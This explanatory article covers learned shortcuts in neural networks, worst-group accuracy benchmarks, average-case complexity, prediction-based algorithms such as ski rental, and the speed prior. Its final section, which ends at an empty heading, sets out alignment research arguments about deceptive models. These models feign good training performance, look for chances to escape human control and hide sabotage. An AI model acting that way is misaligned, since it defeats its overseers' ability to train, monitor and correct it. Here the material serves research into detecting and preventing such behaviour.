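# Speed versus robustness in learned AI shortcuts under rare conditions

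## What shortcuts, speed pressure and rare conditions mean

In machine learning, a shortcut is a way of reaching an answer with little computation that a system learns during training. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, starts with arbitrary numerical settings called weights. Training then adjusts the weights until the network gets most of a large set of examples right. Because training usually scores only the answers and not the method, the network can learn a rule that takes little computation and works on most inputs. Natural selection works on animals in a comparable way. In both cases, the question is whether rules that use few resources are reliable only under common conditions, and whether pressure to be fast or save resources makes the rare failures worse.

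Calendar software offers a simple example that involves no learning. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 had no 29 February, as the Journal of Accountancy's *excel date formatting* explains. The early spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 nevertheless treated 1900 as a leap year. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, this made leap years easier for the program to handle and did no harm to almost all date calculations. A rule that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099. But when someone enters dates from early 1900, the program counts two days from 28 February to 1 March instead of one. Microsoft copied the error into Excel so that both programs would number dates the same way.

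People make two claims about rules like this one. The weak claim is that some rules that save time or computation fail in the tail, meaning on inputs that are rare in a given distribution. The leap-year rule is enough to establish that. The strong claim is that these failures are caused by speed pressure, which is any part of training or selection that rewards using less time, computation, memory or text per answer. To support this, an experimenter has to vary the pressure, hold everything else constant, and find that performance falls on rare inputs, preferably by more than on common ones. Finding a fast rule that fails is not enough, because training may have produced the rule without any reward for speed.

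### Two senses of "shortcut"

A computational shortcut computes an answer in far fewer sequential steps than the step-by-step method. Formal treatments measure this as depth, the number of steps that have to follow one another. For example, finding the weekday 1,000 days after a Monday takes 1,000 steps if you count forward. A shortcut is to divide 1,000 by 7, which leaves a remainder of 6, and six days after a Monday is a Sunday. The division works for any number of days, so this shortcut is exact and doesn't fail on rare inputs. The leap-year rule in Lotus 1-2-3 was instead a heuristic, a rule that takes little computation and usually gives a right or good answer, but isn't guaranteed to do so for every input.

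A statistical shortcut is a rule that gives correct answers on the training data without relying on what makes them correct, so it can fail on other data. The standard account is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and no test on similar pictures could have shown which one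 the network was using.

Geirhos and colleagues also collected cases from practice. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was among that hospital's patients.

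In an ordinary image network, a statistical shortcut such as the position rule is easier to learn but no faster to run. The network performs the same arithmetic on every picture of a given size, whether its weights respond to shape or to position.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the task that made such failures easy to measure. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and the network has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the background predicts the answer fairly well. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (about 1.2%) show a waterbird on land.

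Bird type and background divide the images into four groups. Average accuracy is measured across all four, while worst-group accuracy is measured only on the group where the system does worst. After standard training, a common image network called ResNet50 reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The network had fitted the training images of every group perfectly, so the weakness appeared only on new images. In a test set with the same mix of groups as the training set, a network could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

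Standard training minimises the average error over all examples. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the error of the group that currently has the highest error. They ran each procedure to completion in some runs and stopped it early in others.

| What training minimised on Waterbirds | Length of training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
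|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | Full | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst group's error | Full | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Average error | Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Worst group's error | Stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The comparison suggests that the effect of a short training run depends heavily on the training objective. When the objective was average error, shorter training lowered the network's average accuracy by 3.5 points and its worst-group accuracy by 53.3 points. Taken alone, that result looks like evidence for a version of the strong claim that concerns training cost instead of speed. But the same short training produced the best worst-group result in the table when the objective gave the rare group adequate weight. The drop also did not appear on a text task in which a network judges whether one sentence follows from another. Worst-group accuracy on that task was 65.7% after full training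 and 66.0% after early stopping. The researchers stopped early to keep the networks from fitting the training data too closely, not to save money.

### Shortcuts in current systems

These results are old and come from networks that are small by present standards, but Waterbirds is still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing remedies lose worst-group accuracy on it when the mix of species within the rare group changes.

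In newer models, high overall accuracy still does not guarantee high accuracy on the worst group. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 publicly available models that match images to text. One test, UrbanCars, places city cars and country cars on city or country backgrounds and adds a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Both the background and the object may point to the wrong answer. Two models scored almost the same on ImageNet, the usual test of object recognition (83.1% and 83.0%), but scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst UrbanCars groups. Training data made a large difference. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of roughly similar size. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters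 (weights), so the finding may not carry over to the biggest commercial systems.

Some of the cues are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into numerical summaries for other programs to use. Cameras and file compression leave faint traces in images, and certain traces tend to appear with certain subjects. To test whether networks use these traces, the researchers recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 JPEG settings and varied how closely the setting was tied to the type of object. As the tie grew tighter, accuracy rose on test images with the same artificial pattern but eventually fell on ordinary ones. A developer who had only the matching test images would have thought the network was improving.

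Stojnić and colleagues explain the result by saying that training favours simple signals and that compression traces are simpler than objects. When they weakened the traces by adding blurring and colour changes during training on the original images, accuracy on a separate set of sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. They also applied a correction to trained encoders, which helped many of them on unfamiliar images but sometimes hurt those that had relied little on the traces.

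Robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, show the same pattern. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel in simulation. All three instead went to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of their training data. The data came from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so the look of a scene was enough to predict the task.

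Xing and colleagues put a number on this for two sub-datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, assuming that viewpoint and task vary independently inside each one. The strength of the link between viewpoint and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks inside the two sub-datasets, measured as entropy in bits. If each sub-dataset has a single viewpoint and a single task, C is 0 and the link is 1: the viewpoint reveals the task completely, and the policy has no need of the instruction. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the link falls to one third. Shared material weakens the link further. On a real robot, a policy called π0 succeeded in 20% of trials when instruction and viewpoint no longer matched. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from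 both viewpoints, it succeeded in 75%.

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right, as instructed. In the demonstrations, a purple cup with a blue towel behind it always went left, and a green cup on a plain table always went right. One policy, SmolVLA-V1, succeeded in every trial with these pairings. When the researchers crossed the pairings, for instance by asking for the purple cup to go right, the policy failed every time and attempted the task that matched the colours. A related policy with a different pretrained vision-language component, trained on the same demonstrations, succeeded in 47.5% of the crossed trials, so the data alone did not determine the outcome.

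The researchers also devised a remedy that makes the visual cue unreliable during training. It raised SmolVLA-V1 to 100% on the crossed trials. In simulation, it worked less well for a larger policy, π0.5, which still followed the cue after one of three training runs.

### What counts as an unusual input

The examples so far involve several kinds of unusual input, and a result about one kind may not hold for another. Each kind is unusual relative to the training distribution, which is the range of inputs in the training data and how often each occurs.

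- A rare input belongs to the distribution in question but seldom turns up. The waterbird on land is an example.
- A hard input needs more computation or better evidence than most inputs do, however often it turns up. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of a small, half-hidden spoon and a baseball glove far from the camera. Models missed these objects even after retraining had reduced their reliance on context, so the shortcut was not the main obstacle.
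- An out-of-distribution input comes from a different mix than the training distribution. The robot's purple cup with an instruction to go right had never occurred in training at all.
- An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen in order to make the system fail. Geirhos and colleagues mention changes to an image that people cannot see and that completely derail a network's answer.

These kinds of input overlap, but rarity is different from difficulty. A date in February 1900 is rare in most spreadsheets but no harder than any other date, while a distant, blurred object may be common and hard. An adversary who finds a failure that normally occurs once in a thousand inputs can trigger it every time. "Robustness" means how well performance holds on rare, shifted or deliberately chosen inputs, so anyone using the term needs to specify which inputs they mean.

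### What counts as cheap

A learned system needs time, memory and money. The time per answer is how long a user waits, and the size of the network determines how much memory it needs. The cost of training, which includes collecting data, is mostly paid once, before anyone uses the system.

A system that is small, fast to run or quick to train need not be the other two. A table of stored answers is fast but can be enormous, while a small network that runs many times for each answer is compact but slow. Developers may also train a small network for a very long time because it will need little compute to run afterwards. Size alone is a poor guide to how a model handles rare groups, so the relation has to be tested directly. SmolVLA, for example, is much smaller than π0 and followed the visual cue less often.

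None of the experiments above included time in the training objective. The star and moon network, the Waterbirds classifiers and the robot policies all learned their shortcuts while training rewarded only accuracy or imitation. These experiments are therefore good evidence for the weak claim but provide little evidence about the strong one.

### A worked example of speed pressure

Speed pressure can be written as an objective that training tries to make as small as possible:

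expected error cost + λ × expected time.

λ (lambda) is the penalty for each unit of time a method takes. At λ = 0, only errors count. As λ rises, a slower method must avoid more errors to do as well overall as a faster one.

Take two methods. A careful method needs 10 units of time and never errs. A shortcut needs 2 units and errs on one input in 1,000, and each error costs 100. The careful method scores 10λ. The shortcut scores 0.001 × 100 + 2λ, which is 0.1 + 2λ. The shortcut wins when

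0.1 + 2λ < 10λ, that is, when λ > 0.1/8 = 0.0125.

So far the tradeoff is reasonable, because above 0.0125 the time saved outweighs the errors, at least if λ and the penalty for an error are what the designer intends.

Training uses a sample of inputs, and how often a case appears in the sample can differ from its true frequency. If a rare case makes up 1 in 1,000 inputs, the chance that it never appears in a random sample of 500 is 0.999^500, or about 0.61.

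| Rare cases among 500 samples | Probability | Average error cost in the sample | The shortcut wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0 | λ is above 0 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.2 | λ is above 0.025 |
| Two or more | 0.09 | 0.4 or more | λ is above 0.05, or a higher threshold |

In about six samples out of ten, any positive penalty on time selects the shortcut, however serious the error. Without a time penalty (λ = 0), the two methods tie on such a sample, and another factor, such as ease of learning, determines which is selected. The strong claim is therefore right that speed pressure can cause the failure, but removing the pressure does not guarantee the careful method.

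The shortcut does even more damage if the rare input becomes more common after training. Suppose λ is 0.02 and the designer correctly chose the shortcut because its score of 0.14 was lower than the careful method's 0.20. If the rare input later makes up one case in 20, the shortcut's score rises to 5.04, while the careful method's stays at 0.20.

The example omits a system that chooses between the two methods. If a check took 1 unit of time and always recognised the rare case, a system could run it first, then use the shortcut on common inputs and the careful method on the rare one. This would take about 3.01 units on average and never produce errors. At the true frequencies, this combination beats the careful method at every positive λ, and it beats the shortcut until λ reaches about 0.099. Much therefore depends on whether a fast check exists. Even if one does, training on a sample without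 the rare case would not favour keeping the check, since it only adds time.

### Why ordinary tests miss the tail

Developers usually test a trained system by setting aside some of the available data at random and measuring accuracy on it. Rare cases are about as rare in this test set as in the training data, and may not appear in it at all.

If a system passes each of n independent tests, a statistical rule of thumb puts the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate at about 3/n. A system with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

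The shortcut in the worked example fails once in 1,000 inputs. It would pass all of 1,000 random tests about 37% of the time, and passing them all would rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests with no failures, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many. Where one error would be very damaging, random testing soon becomes impractical, and testers have to seek out the rare cases or build them.

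The bound also applies only to inputs from the distribution that supplied the tests. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) points out that a robot policy can ignore part of its instruction and still score well on a benchmark because the objects stay in the same places. The cup-placing robot failed none of its 40 trials with familiar pairings, so the rule of three puts its failure rate on those pairings below about 7.5%. It failed all 40 trials with crossed pairings.

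## Theory of algorithms that are fast on most inputs

Testing can only bound how often a fast method fails. For some problems, mathematicians can also ask whether every fast method must fail on some inputs. The weekday calculation, for example, is both fast and exact. For many other problems, most researchers believe that every fast method fails on some inputs, but nobody has proved it.

Many of these problems belong to NP, the family of problems whose solutions are quick to check. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. For example, a plan for fitting parcels into a fixed number of lorries is quick to check, but finding one may mean searching through an enormous number of plans. P is the family of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. If P and NP are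 different, as most researchers expect, then no polynomial-time method is right on every input of the hardest NP problems, called NP-complete.

In that case, every fast method for such a problem makes infinitely many mistakes (Bogdanov and Trevisan, *Average-Case Complexity*, 2008). The mistakes can still be very rare. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) discusses limits on how rarely heuristics can err. A standard result of this kind is that, unless P equals NP, the number of wrong answers on inputs of length n cannot stay below any fixed power of n. But even 100^10 errors among the 2^100 strings of 100 bits would be only about one error per 13 billion strings.

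### Wrong answers and missing answers

Average-case complexity is the study of how hard a problem is on inputs from a stated distribution. Defining "fast on most inputs" takes some care, because one very slow input can dominate the average. Suppose a method takes n² steps on every input of length n except one, where it takes 2^n. If all 2^n inputs are equally likely, the bad input adds only about one step to the average. A second method that takes the square of that number of steps on each input usually takes n⁴ steps, which is still polynomial, but the bad input now adds 2^n steps to the average. The median is too insensitive to slow inputs, since it stays low even if a third of all inputs take exponential time.

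Leonid Levin, who founded the theory in the 1980s, required that inputs be rarer the longer the algorithm takes on them. In Bogdanov and Trevisan's version, the share of inputs that take t steps or more must be at most p(n)/t^ε, where n is the input size, p is a polynomial and ε is a positive constant. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) explains this as a contest between someone who poses problems and someone who solves them. A poser who samples problems at random needs at least t^ε steps to find one that takes t steps to solve, so the poser has at most a polynomial advantage.

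Another way to define success is to let the user choose an acceptable failure rate, δ:

- A heuristic scheme always stops within a time that is polynomial in n/δ, and gives a wrong answer on at most a fraction δ of inputs.
- An errorless scheme has the same kind of time limit but never gives a wrong answer. On at most a fraction δ of inputs, it outputs "don't know".

Both definitions limit how much extra time a program may use to make failures rarer. If the time limit is (n/δ)², for example, lowering δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 allows the program 100 times as many steps. To rule out every failure among 2^n equally likely inputs, δ has to fall below 1/2^n, which raises the time limit above 4^n. A method can therefore make failures steadily rarer with moderate increases in running time without ever offering a practical way to remove them all.

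A user of an errorless scheme can also get missing answers by running it for longer. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a program that runs the scheme with δ = 1/2, tries again with δ = 1/4 if the output is "don't know", and keeps halving δ until it gets an answer. After ten rounds, fewer than one input in 1,000 remains unanswered. The answer is always right, but the rare inputs take longer. This does not work with a heuristic scheme, which can return a wrong answer instead of "don't know", so the program would stop without detecting the error.

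### When hard inputs are hard to find

Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each compatible with what researchers could prove. In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something close to it holds, so NP problems are easy. In Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania, people can easily generate hard problems, and the three worlds differ in how much cryptography those problems support. In Heuristica, hard inputs exist, but finding them is intractable. Impagliazzo imagines a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss. In that world, the teacher might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day, and a year to find one that he cannot solve in a month.

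Impagliazzo gives two reasons to think that rare failures could matter in Heuristica. One is that solving a problem often leads to another problem. Suppose each problem takes twice as long to solve as to think up, and the time to think it up includes all the earlier work. The total time then triples with each problem, and after ten problems it is 59,049 times the time it took to think up the first one.

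The other reason is that the distribution of inputs can change. Suppose an engineer wants the smallest electronic circuit that performs a given function, and searches for it using a fast method that checks whether a circuit performs the function. In Heuristica, such a method works on most circuits, but the search leads to unusually small ones, where the method may fail. A low failure rate on typical inputs therefore gives little assurance when another program selects the inputs.

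The guarantee depends so heavily on the distribution that under one distribution, the average case is as hard as the worst case. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a proof of this by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, in which inputs with shorter descriptions are more likely. If a method fails on some inputs of length n, then "the first input of length n on which this method fails" is a short description of one of them. That input therefore has a noticeable probability, so the method cannot have a very low failure rate. There may be no practical program that can sample from this distribution, but the proof shows why nobody can expect a heuristic to do well on average under every distribution.

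Researchers still cannot rule out Heuristica. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, study the question for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger family that includes NP and the circuit problem. Shuichi Hirahara had proved that if every problem in this family is easy on average, then each can be solved in at most 2^O(n/log n) steps on any input. For n = 1,000 and a hidden constant of 1, that is about 2^100 steps, which is fewer than 2^1,000 but still far too many. Goldberg and colleagues show that ruling out this larger version of Heuristica is equivalent to proving a link between two problems about how far data can be compressed. They also show that relativizing techniques, a common class of proof methods, cannot establish the link.

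### Rare cases that cost time

Quicksort, a widely used sorting algorithm, is slow on rare inputs but still sorts them correctly. It chooses one item as a pivot, moves smaller items before it and larger items after it, and then sorts each part the same way. Sorting a million items in random order takes about 25 million comparisons. If the program always chooses the first item as the pivot and the list is already sorted, each round removes only one item, and sorting takes about 500 billion comparisons. Sorted lists are vanishingly rare among random orderings but common in real data. Choosing the pivot at random solves this problem, because no particular list is then reliably slow.

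The simplex method solves linear programs, which ask for the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, such as the most profitable mix of products from limited materials. The permitted solutions form a many-sided shape, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the result until it can go no further. It is usually fast, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed distorted cubes on which a standard version of the method visits every corner. With 50 variables there are 2^50 corners, and a computer that visited a million a second would need about 36 years.

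To explain why users seldom meet such cases, Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined worst-case and average-case analysis. In smoothed analysis, an opponent chooses the worst input x, and small random errors g, scaled by a noise level σ, then change its numbers. The measure is

the maximum over x of the average over g of T(x + σg),

where T is the running time. For the simplex method, this grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/σ. The extremely slow inputs depend on exact relationships between numbers, and a little noise destroys them.

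The original bound, proportional to σ^(−30) · d^55 · n^86 for d variables, n constraints and noise of size σ, was far too large to explain the simplex method's speed in practice. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) lowers the bound to about σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4) steps for one version of the method. Making the noise 100 times smaller multiplies this bound by 10, whereas it multiplied the original by 10^60. The paper also proves that no simplex method can have a better dependence on noise, apart from logarithmic factors. These results do not protect a system from an adversary who can set every digit of the input after the noise is added.

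### Decisions that rely on predictions

Sometimes a program has to act before it has all the relevant information, and extra computing time would not help. Research on algorithms with predictions examines how far such a program should trust a forecast, which may come from a trained network. In early examples, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii studied caching (choosing what to keep in a computer's fast memory), and Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar (2018) studied ski rental.

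*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) sets out the two usual measures, consistency and robustness. Both divide the quantity the program is meant to minimize by the lowest value possible with full knowledge of the future. Consistency is the worst value of this ratio when the prediction is correct. Robustness is the worst value over all inputs and all predictions. Lower is better for both, and 1 is perfect.

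In the ski-rental problem, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, without knowing how many days the season will last. A skier who knew the season's length would pay the smaller of b and the number of days. Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to buy at the start of day b, which always costs less than twice that minimum. Purohit and colleagues' rule adds a predicted season length y and a setting λ, between 0 and 1, that controls how cautiously the rule treats the prediction. This λ is unrelated to the time penalty in the earlier worked example.

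1. If y is at least b, buy at the start of day λb.
2. If y is less than b, keep renting and buy only at the start of day b/λ.
3. If the season ends before the buying day, never buy.

Fractions of a day round up. Buying at the start of day M costs M − 1 in rent plus b for the skis, and both bounds follow from this.

Suppose first that the prediction is correct. If the season is short, the skier never buys and pays the minimum. If it is long, the minimum is b and the skier pays λb − 1 + b, which is less than (1 + λ)b. The consistency is therefore at most 1 + λ.

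If the rule predicts a long season but the season ends on the day the skier buys, the skier pays λb − 1 + b, when renting throughout would have cost λb. If the rule predicts a short season but the season continues to day b/λ, the skier pays b/λ − 1 + b instead of b. The ratio is just under 1 + 1/λ in both cases. These are the worst cases, so the robustness is at most 1 + 1/λ.

The table shows the ratios when skis cost 100.

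| Rule | Buying day | Correct prediction of a long season | Long season predicted, but it ends on the buying day | Short season predicted, but it reaches the buying day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| λ = 0.5 | 50 or 200 | 1.49 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| λ = 0.1 | 10 or 1,000 | 1.09 | 10.9 | 10.99 |

Moving λ from 0.5 to 0.1 saves 40 in a correctly predicted long season, but raises the worst possible bill after a wrong prediction from 299 to 1,099. This is a precise example of a system that does better in expected conditions at the risk of larger losses in unexpected ones.

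### Whether the trade-off is necessary

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) proved that when b is large, no rule of this kind can improve one bound without worsening the other. A formula in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) shows why. Suppose skiers can buy at any moment T. A rule then has robustness r only if T is between b/(r − 1) and b(r − 1). Buying earlier costs too much if the season ends right after, and buying later costs too much if it continues. If the prediction is a very long season, even the earliest permitted purchase costs b + b/(r − 1), which equals (1 + λ)b when r = 1 + 1/λ.

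Choosing the buying day at random helps a little. For large b, when cost is averaged over the random choice, Wei and Zhang's formulas give a consistency of about 1.27 and a robustness of 2.54 at λ = 0.5, and about 1.05 and 10.5 at λ = 0.1. The trade-off remains, and *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) proves a similar one for a network problem that includes ski rental as a special case.

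The two bounds describe only the worst prediction, and Li and colleagues found that the original rule is unnecessarily risky for many others. When the predicted season is short, waiting until day b/λ to buy has no benefit. Buying on day b costs the same if the prediction is correct, and its worst ratio is below 2 for any λ. With λ = 0.1 and skis costing 100, this reduces the maximum cost from 1,099 to 199.

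The improvement can also apply when the predicted season is slightly longer than b. For a prediction of 104 days, the original rule with λ = 0.1 buys on day 10 and pays 109 if the prediction is correct. Li and colleagues' rule rents for 104 days and buys on day 105 if the season continues. It pays 104 if the prediction is correct, and its worst ratio is 2.04 instead of 10.9. In such cases, the original rule's poor worst-case performance came from its design and was not necessary for doing well in the common case.

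Under the new rule, the bill jumps from 104 to 204 if the season lasts 105 days instead of 104, because the skier buys on the last day. Li and colleagues recognise that small prediction errors can cause such jumps, and propose a version of consistency that allows for them. They develop it for one-max search, the problem of choosing when to accept an offer without knowing whether a better one will follow.

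The ski-rental trade-off exists because the skier does not know when the season will end, and a faster computer would not help. With an NP problem, the program has all the information it needs but may not have enough time to use it. Evidence of a trade-off in ski rental is therefore not evidence of one in NP problems, or vice versa.

### A fast method with a slow fallback

Where more computing time would help, programs often use a fast method for most inputs and a slow, reliable one for the rest. Introsort, a version of quicksort, counts how many times it has split the list and switches to a slower method with a guaranteed time limit if the count gets too high. The rare case is easy to recognise here because the failure is a delay, which a program can measure without knowing anything else about the input.

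Wrong answers are harder to recognise. The earlier worked example assumed a perfect check that took 1 unit of time, while the shortcut took 2 and the careful method took 10. Suppose the check misses one rare case in ten and raises a false alarm on 5% of common inputs. The average time then rises from about 3.01 to about 3.41 units. Even if the careful method is perfect, one input in 10,000 still gets a wrong answer, because the check fails to send it to that method.

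For some problems, a proposed solution is easy to check. If a program outputs a plan for loading the lorries, another program can quickly confirm that everything fits. But if it reports that no such plan exists, there may be no short proof to check, which makes errors hard to detect for NP problems in general.

Impagliazzo asked in 1995 whether NP problems that have good heuristic schemes must also have good errorless ones. That is, he asked whether a method that is sometimes wrong can always be turned into one that reports failure instead of giving a wrong answer. *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity* (Hirahara and Santhanam, 2022) links one form of this question to the existence of instance checkers for NP. An instance checker is a program that tests another program's answer on a given input. It can run that program on other inputs, and it must almost never accept a wrong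 answer, even if the program is completely unreliable. Whether NP-complete problems have such checkers is a long-standing open question.

Hirahara and Santhanam settled the matter for some other families. One result concerns very shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If such circuits can solve all problems in P on average with occasional errors, they can also do so with "don't know" answers in place of the errors. The result covers the whole family together, so it does not provide a reliable check for any particular existing circuit.

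It can matter a great deal whether an algorithm gives wrong answers on some inputs or outputs "don't know" instead. *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP* (Liu and Pass, 2023) studies the problem of measuring how far a string can be compressed when running time also counts. This problem is hard on average for methods that may make errors if and only if a basic ingredient of cryptography exists. If it is hard only for errorless methods, which may output "don't know" but never a wrong answer, the result is much weaker and implies only that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast randomised solution.

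### What carries over to trained networks

An ordinary image classifier cannot take longer on a difficult picture, as quicksort can on a difficult list, so it fails by giving a wrong or uncertain answer. It therefore resembles a heuristic scheme more than an errorless one, but it has no guaranteed bound δ on its error rate. A network can output a low confidence score, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it will do so whenever it is wrong.

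Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, networks whose size grows only polynomially must fail on some inputs of an NP-complete problem. This result applies to inputs of growing length, while a real network has a fixed size and handles inputs up to some limit. Many tasks may be much easier than NP-complete problems, and later experiments with small sequence models show that some step-by-step tasks have exact solutions with very few sequential steps. Even when a reliable fast method provably exists, training may not find it.

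The theory is more directly useful when a network supplies predictions to a conventional algorithm. In ski rental with λ = 0.5, the cost stays below three times the minimum even if the network is wrong every time. This guarantee is possible because the designer knows what each action costs and can limit the damage from a wrong prediction. Li and colleagues tested their rules on a practical version of the problem, deciding when an idle computer should switch to a low-power state. An image classifier that has to name the bird in a photograph, by contrast, has no safe alternative to its prediction unless its designers add one.

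## Arguments about rewarding fast computation in training

Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have proposed rewarding speed during training as a safeguard. They argue that a system that plans in secret must compute more than one that just does its task. Critics answer that the fastest way to get the training examples right is often to memorise them, which doesn't help with new inputs. Both sides refer to the speed prior, a mathematical rule that favours explanations that are quick to compute.

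### The speed prior

A prior is the probability that someone gives each explanation before seeing any data. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed treating explanations as computer programs. In his theory, every program that reproduces the data has a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a program that takes a billion years has the same weight as one of equal length that takes a second.

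Levin, the founder of average-case complexity, also devised a measure that includes time. The cost of a program is

length + log₂(running time),

and the complexity of a piece of data, written Kt, is the lowest cost of any program that produces it. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit.

Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, used this idea to define the speed prior. He required that the total probability of all data taking more than t steps to compute be inversely proportional to t. He also described a procedure for sampling from the prior. It tosses a coin until heads comes up and sets an initial time limit of 2^i steps, where i is the number of tosses, so each doubling of the initial limit is half as likely. It then runs a program whose bits come from further tosses, halving the limit each time the program reads a new bit.

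In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) introduced a variant of the speed prior that uses Levin complexity directly. They also showed that Schmidhuber's version weights a program by roughly 2^(−2 × length) divided by its running time, so it penalises length twice as heavily as the variant does.

### A table of answers against a short program

Suppose the data are the answers to 60 yes-or-no questions. A general program of 100 bits can compute them all, but it needs 2^40 steps, about a trillion. A lookup table needs 120 bits, 60 for the answers and 60 for the instructions to print them, and takes 128 steps. In the comparison below, a lower score is better, and each extra point halves a program's weight.

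| Rule | Cost of the general program | Cost of the table | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone (Solomonoff) | 100 | 120 | Program |
| Length + log₂(time) (Levin) | 140 | 127 | Table |
| 2 × length + log₂(time) (Schmidhuber) | 240 | 247 | Program |

A lookup table that stores the answers to 60 questions can't answer a 61st, but a general program can work it out. Whether rewarding speed in training favours the general program depends on how much weight running time gets relative to program length.

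The result also depends on the amount of data. With 75 questions, the table scores about 142 under Levin's rule and the general program just over 140, because the table grows by one bit for every answer. A logarithmic penalty on time favours tables only while they are fairly short, whereas a penalty proportional to time, like the one in the worked example with λ, can favour much longer ones.

Filan and colleagues proved that speed priors can learn general rules. If a deterministic polynomial-time process generates a sequence, a predictor based on either version of the prior makes a number of errors that grows at most logarithmically with the sequence's length. The result limits the number of errors but not where they occur, so they could all fall on rare cases. No program can compute either prior in polynomial time, so developers cannot use one directly in training.

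### Why a speed preference might prevent deception

In alignment writing, a deceptive model is one that performs well in training because this will help it pursue a different goal later. The argument that a speed preference works against such models has four premises:

1. An honest model and a deceptive model both have to work out how to do the task.
2. The deceptive model also has to work out that doing the task well serves its other goal, and check whether the time has come to stop cooperating.
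3. This additional reasoning takes time.
4. Training penalises that time by enough to outweigh any advantage the deceptive model has.

If all four hold, training favours the honest model. The fourth is needed because a deceptive model may have a simpler goal. Many long-term goals, including very simple ones, give a model a reason to perform well in training, whereas a goal that matches what people want may take a lot of information to specify.

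*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the additional reasoning in more detail. A capable model could probably conclude easily that it should perform well in training. Checking for a real opportunity to escape human control would be harder, especially if developers set traps that look like opportunities. Sabotaging work while still under supervision would require the most reasoning, since the model would have to hide what it had done, but a deceptive model could choose not to try.

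A deceptive model may need less extra computation if it can remember its conclusions. Hubinger (2022) points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a model with memory could store what training rewards and look it up instead of deriving it each time. Carlsmith replies that the stored conclusion would take up space, much as a more complicated goal would. Training might also preserve the conclusion but remove the goal that led to it, leaving the model without a reason to deceive.

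### How much the extra reasoning costs

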